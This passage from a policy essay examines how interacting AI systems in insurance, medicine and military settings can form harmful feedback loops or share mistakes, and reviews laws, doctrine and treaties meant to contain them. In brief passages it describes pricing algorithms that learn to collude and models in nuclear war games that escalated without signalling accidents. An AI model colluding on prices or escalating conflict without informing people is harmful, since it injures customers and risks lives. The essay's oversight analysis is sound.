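If one organisation runs both systems, it can also put a supervising program in charge of them, which helped in Yin and colleagues' simulations of paired controllers. Rivals have no common supervisor, so they would have to create one to use this option.

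### When a person has to approve

Human approval can stop a loop only if the system waits for an answer. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. It says that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the officer is asleep, confused or busy with another alarm, a system that needs a human to initiate actions does nothing, but one that is only monitored carries on, which could let a mistake spread in a fast exchange.

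The main argument against waiting, also found in the doctrine, is that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

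Speed is one difficulty. Another, Chiodo and Müller argue, is that people may fail to see a problem developing, or may adjust to it even while it harms them. For example, a billing department might hire more staff to answer an insurer's automated questions. Each hire is a sensible response to the backlog, but nobody looks into what is causing it.

Several US states legally require a person to be involved in some insurance coverage decisions. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, so insurers cannot leave these decisions to an algorithm. Arizona introduced a similar requirement for denials in July 2026.

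How well clinician review works depends on how much time the clinician has. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 600 denials a day and a doctor needs ten minutes to read each file. Reading them all would take 100 hours, which would require about 13 doctors working eight-hour days. If the insurer employs two, each file gets 96 seconds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process, but a doctor's signature alone is weak evidence that anyone checked the software's work.

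The state laws also slow insurers but not hospitals, which may still write their appeals automatically. An insurer that must use clinicians has more work to do for each appeal it receives. It might respond by approving more doubtful requests or by requiring approval for fewer treatments. Either would help some patients, but the laws are meant to improve the quality of each denial, and any effect on the contest between insurers and hospitals is incidental.

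### Different models and different suppliers

Slower reactions and human approval do little when decision-makers separately make the same mistake because they use the same tool. Reducing these shared mistakes requires different tools. In the earlier example, five insurers shared a model that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. If two of them switch to a second model with the same error rate but independent mistakes, the share of qualified applicants rejected by all five falls to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A third independent model would cut it to 0.1%, so most of the reduction comes from adding the second.

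Using different models helps less if they tend to make the same errors. If the two models follow a common judgement in 30% of cases, the share rejected by everyone is about 3.7%. Kim and colleagues' job-market simulation gives some evidence that diversity still helps, but buyers would need to compare the models' errors, not just check that the models come from different developers.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to consider the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on. The Act mainly addresses outages and cyberattacks, rather than problems such as a pricing model that runs without interruption but misjudges the same customers at every insurer that uses it. The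 registers could still help supervisors find out which insurers use such a model.

### Competition law after AB 325

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, is one of the first state laws written to regulate common pricing algorithms. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that uses competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The definition includes public data, so it could cover the software used by the Las Vegas hotels.

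The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also forbids using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt the recommended price. Plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust statute no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes it easier to bring a case. This could help with claims like those against MultiPlan, where the existence of an agreement is in dispute.

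AB 325 still does not cover most unintended coordination. In the earlier example, a vendor's update raised two hotels' prices. If the hotels had bought the program independently and were free to ignore it, there would be no agreement or coercion. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 goes further for rented homes. It restricts landlords' use of software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents, even if the landlords have never dealt with each other directly.

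A broader ban would have drawbacks, because the same software may also help a hotel fill empty rooms by cutting its prices. A law could instead target conduct that makes sense only if rivals keep their prices high, which the regret test is meant to measure. Such a law would cover algorithms that learn to collude without sharing a vendor, but courts would first need a reliable version of the test.

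In the United States, federal antitrust law largely leaves the business of insurance to states that regulate it. Congress removed most of this exemption for health insurance in January 2021, but it still applies to car and home insurance. For those products, the state regulators who review insurers' rates may be better placed than federal courts to notice when competitors' premiums move together.

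### Insurance and medical rules

Rules for AI in insurance and medicine mostly call for assessing each company's system on its own. The table shows which of the main civilian rules also cover interactions between systems.

| Rule | What it covers | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | Pricing tools that competitors share | Interaction, if there is an agreement or coercion |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Includes life and health insurance and many medical devices | Interaction, where relevant |
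| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms' technology suppliers | Dependence on the same supplier |
| State laws on clinicians' decisions | Denials of care | Each decision |
| NAIC model bulletin | US insurers' use of AI | Each insurer's systems |
| EIOPA opinion | Insurance AI outside the AI Act's high-risk category | Each insurer's systems |

The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, adopted its model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have since issued it. Under it, insurers should run a written programme for managing their AI systems, including those they buy from vendors, and regulators may ask for the records. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion in August 2025 that covers similar ground, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An insurer could follow either document while its premiums rose in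 step with its competitors'. But a regulator could use the vendor records to discover that several insurers in the same state rely on the same AI model.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to examine how AI systems interact. It classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI for car or home insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's inputs.

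These duties fit the hospital example, in which a model for kidney injury changed the data that a mortality model later learned from. But the kidney model's vendor may not know what else the hospital runs. The phrase "where relevant" also lets the vendor decide that an interaction it cannot see is irrelevant. A hospital could help by giving each vendor a list of the other models that affect the same patients.

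The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary billing and retail pricing software also generally falls outside its high-risk category, so the duty to analyse interaction does not cover the two civilian fields with the strongest evidence from real use. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, there will be no record of whether providers' analyses find anything.

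### Rules for weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review if they work under an operator's supervision, including those that protect crewed ships from sudden attack. The automated air defences in the earlier example of two navies could therefore be exempt.

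Two of the directive's requirements would help against escalation. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions, which works as a circuit breaker for one side of a conflict. Testers must also try the weapon against adversaries that adapt to it. This requirement comes closest to addressing interaction between algorithms, although the testers have to guess how a real opponent's software would adapt.

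The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons may soon change. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that a presidential memorandum in June told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which are all properties of a single system. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, adds that the Pentagon had 90 days to update its policy. That period ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 text.

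Any new version will have to settle what it covers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) identifies disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on a Senate panel's proposals, which need further votes to become law.

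Suppliers can also limit how their models are used. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and made a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's national security chief said that its contract allows access only through the cloud, so nobody can build the models directly into weapons or sensors. This makes weapons less likely to react to each other in a loop, but a model in the cloud can still advise a commander to escalate. The speed of the replacement suggests that one supplier's refusal has little effect when a competitor will take the contract.

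### Agreements between rival states

Sometimes a loop ends as soon as each side learns the other's rule. Chiodo and Müller describe a dinner at which the host kept refilling a guest's plate because he thought an empty plate was impolite, while the guest kept eating because leaving food was impolite in her culture. The loop ended when one of the authors explained each person's custom to the other. Rival militaries will not explain their software so freely, but they can agree on how to behave when their forces meet.

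The usual model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It barred their ships from simulating attacks on each other, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, and set up regular meetings between the navies. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems. For the two navies in the strait, it might forbid automatic use of fire-control radar against a lone drone, or require a standard warning signal first. Each side could see whether the other was complying without inspecting its code. No such agreement exists yet, and the 1972 agreement applied to human captains, who could use their judgement in unclear cases.

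In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a more modest step, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares it to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used the hotline to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about election interference. The new channel has no means of verification or enforcement. Such arrangements are also easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under a European agreement.

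A channel of this kind addresses a failure in Payne's nuclear games, where no model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident. Its usefulness depends on details that the September announcements left open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that either government could easily assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A phone call would also be far too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds. It could only interrupt the slower stage that follows, when leaders decide how to respond.

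The two countries also agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After their leaders met again in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

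Even if put in writing, the promise would cover only part of the problem. Switching on a radar or jamming a signal is not a major operation, but a series of such moves could lead two navies to think one was necessary. A person would then approve it in response to a threat that automated systems had helped create. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

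Wider talks have moved slowly. At the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the final declaration. Hiebert lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the previous declaration in 2024. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the UN's first meeting on military AI in general, held in June. Many participants warned that faster decisions could cause unintended escalation. But the United States did not attend, Russia opposed any binding measure, and the participants agreed on little except further consultation.

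Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have a longer history. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing an international instrument. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

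The Red Cross wants the eventual treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. This would remove some of the weapons most likely to start an escalation spiral. However, the booksellers' programs were each completely predictable, and together they still produced a result that neither seller expected. A treaty that certified weapons one by one could therefore approve two weapons that are dangerous together. Limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons may operate would do more to prevent spirals, because they reduce the number of encounters regardless of what the software does.

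### Registers, licences and governance tiers

For algorithms in general, Chiodo and Müller propose a phased-in register of systems in use, licences for those who develop and deploy them, and duties to monitor the systems and intervene. They point out that no comprehensive register exists, so even a careful developer cannot find out which other systems its own will interact with. A register would have helped the kidney model's vendor and would let regulators see which competitors share a tool, but it would not by itself change how any system behaves.

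Licensing could reduce the number of systems and therefore their interactions. But this conflicts with the case for diversity, because companies that lose their own algorithms would probably share the remaining ones. Regulators would have fewer reaction loops to test, but each mistake would affect more people. They would have to decide whether interactions or shared mistakes are the greater danger in a particular field. Where people can apply elsewhere after a rejection, as in insurance, having several models is worth the extra testing. For devices that treat the same patient, a few well-tested combinations are probably safer.

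Who can carry out such measures depends on how much authority the parties share. The table gives a health care example for each of Reid and colleagues' three governance tiers.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A hospital's own panel of diagnostic agents | The hospital can change or stop any of them |
| Federated governance | Hospitals' and insurers' agents on a shared platform for prior authorization | The members, through the platform's rules |
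| Open environments | A hospital's agent dealing with unknown agents on the internet | Each organisation controls only its own agent |

A supervising program suits the first tier, and a limit on automated rounds suits the second. Controls in the third tier depend on public infrastructure that no single organisation can build, such as standards for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues say that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks in that tier, and they describe those gaps without recommending policies.

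The tiers are a way of assigning work, and nobody has shown that organisations using them have fewer failures. The tiers also cover only agents based on language models. Opposing militaries resemble the open tier in that no authority governs them both. However, they know who their counterpart is and can negotiate with it, whereas a hospital's agent may never identify who runs the other agent.

### Cost, secrecy and liability

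Testing systems together is expensive. If one joint test costs $10,000, testing all 190 pairs among 20 systems costs $1.9 million, and every update adds to the cost. Large vendors can spread the cost over many customers, but small ones may leave the market, which would again concentrate it. Regulators could limit the cost by requiring joint tests only for systems that act on the same patient, customer or target and respond without waiting for a person.

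The need for secrecy is a reasonable objection to a public register. No military will publish how its weapons respond, because an enemy could exploit that information. In insurance, publishing each company's pricing method could make tacit collusion easier, because competitors would know how their rivals will respond to a price cut. A confidential register that only the regulator can read avoids these problems, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know which systems its own will interact with. The regulator could tell the developer which kinds of system are in use without naming their owners.

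Delays from human review matter most where a task was automated for speed. For example, requiring a clinician to approve every dose from a closed-loop controller would remove much of its benefit. A limit on the total dose would contain the damage from a spiral without slowing the controller's response. An insurer's denial of a planned operation seldom has to take effect within seconds, so it can usually wait for a clinician's review.

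Liability is harder to assign, because no one may be at fault. Suppose a patient is injured when a fluid controller and a sedation controller drive each other's doses up. Under ordinary negligence law, the patient has to show that someone was careless. Each manufacturer can reply that its device worked as designed and passed its tests, and the hospital can reply that it bought two approved devices.

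The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes such a claim easier. It covers software and does not require proof of carelessness. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If both manufacturers are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. The foreseeability test leaves gaps, since a manufacturer may not foresee a device that a competitor launches years later. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss, so it would not help people who had paid too much for insurance.

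Injured patients can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. Since 1988, the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund, financed by a levy on automated medical devices, could pay patients injured by those devices. Setting a lower rate for devices that had passed joint tests with other companies' devices would give manufacturers a reason to do such testing, which a flat levy would not.
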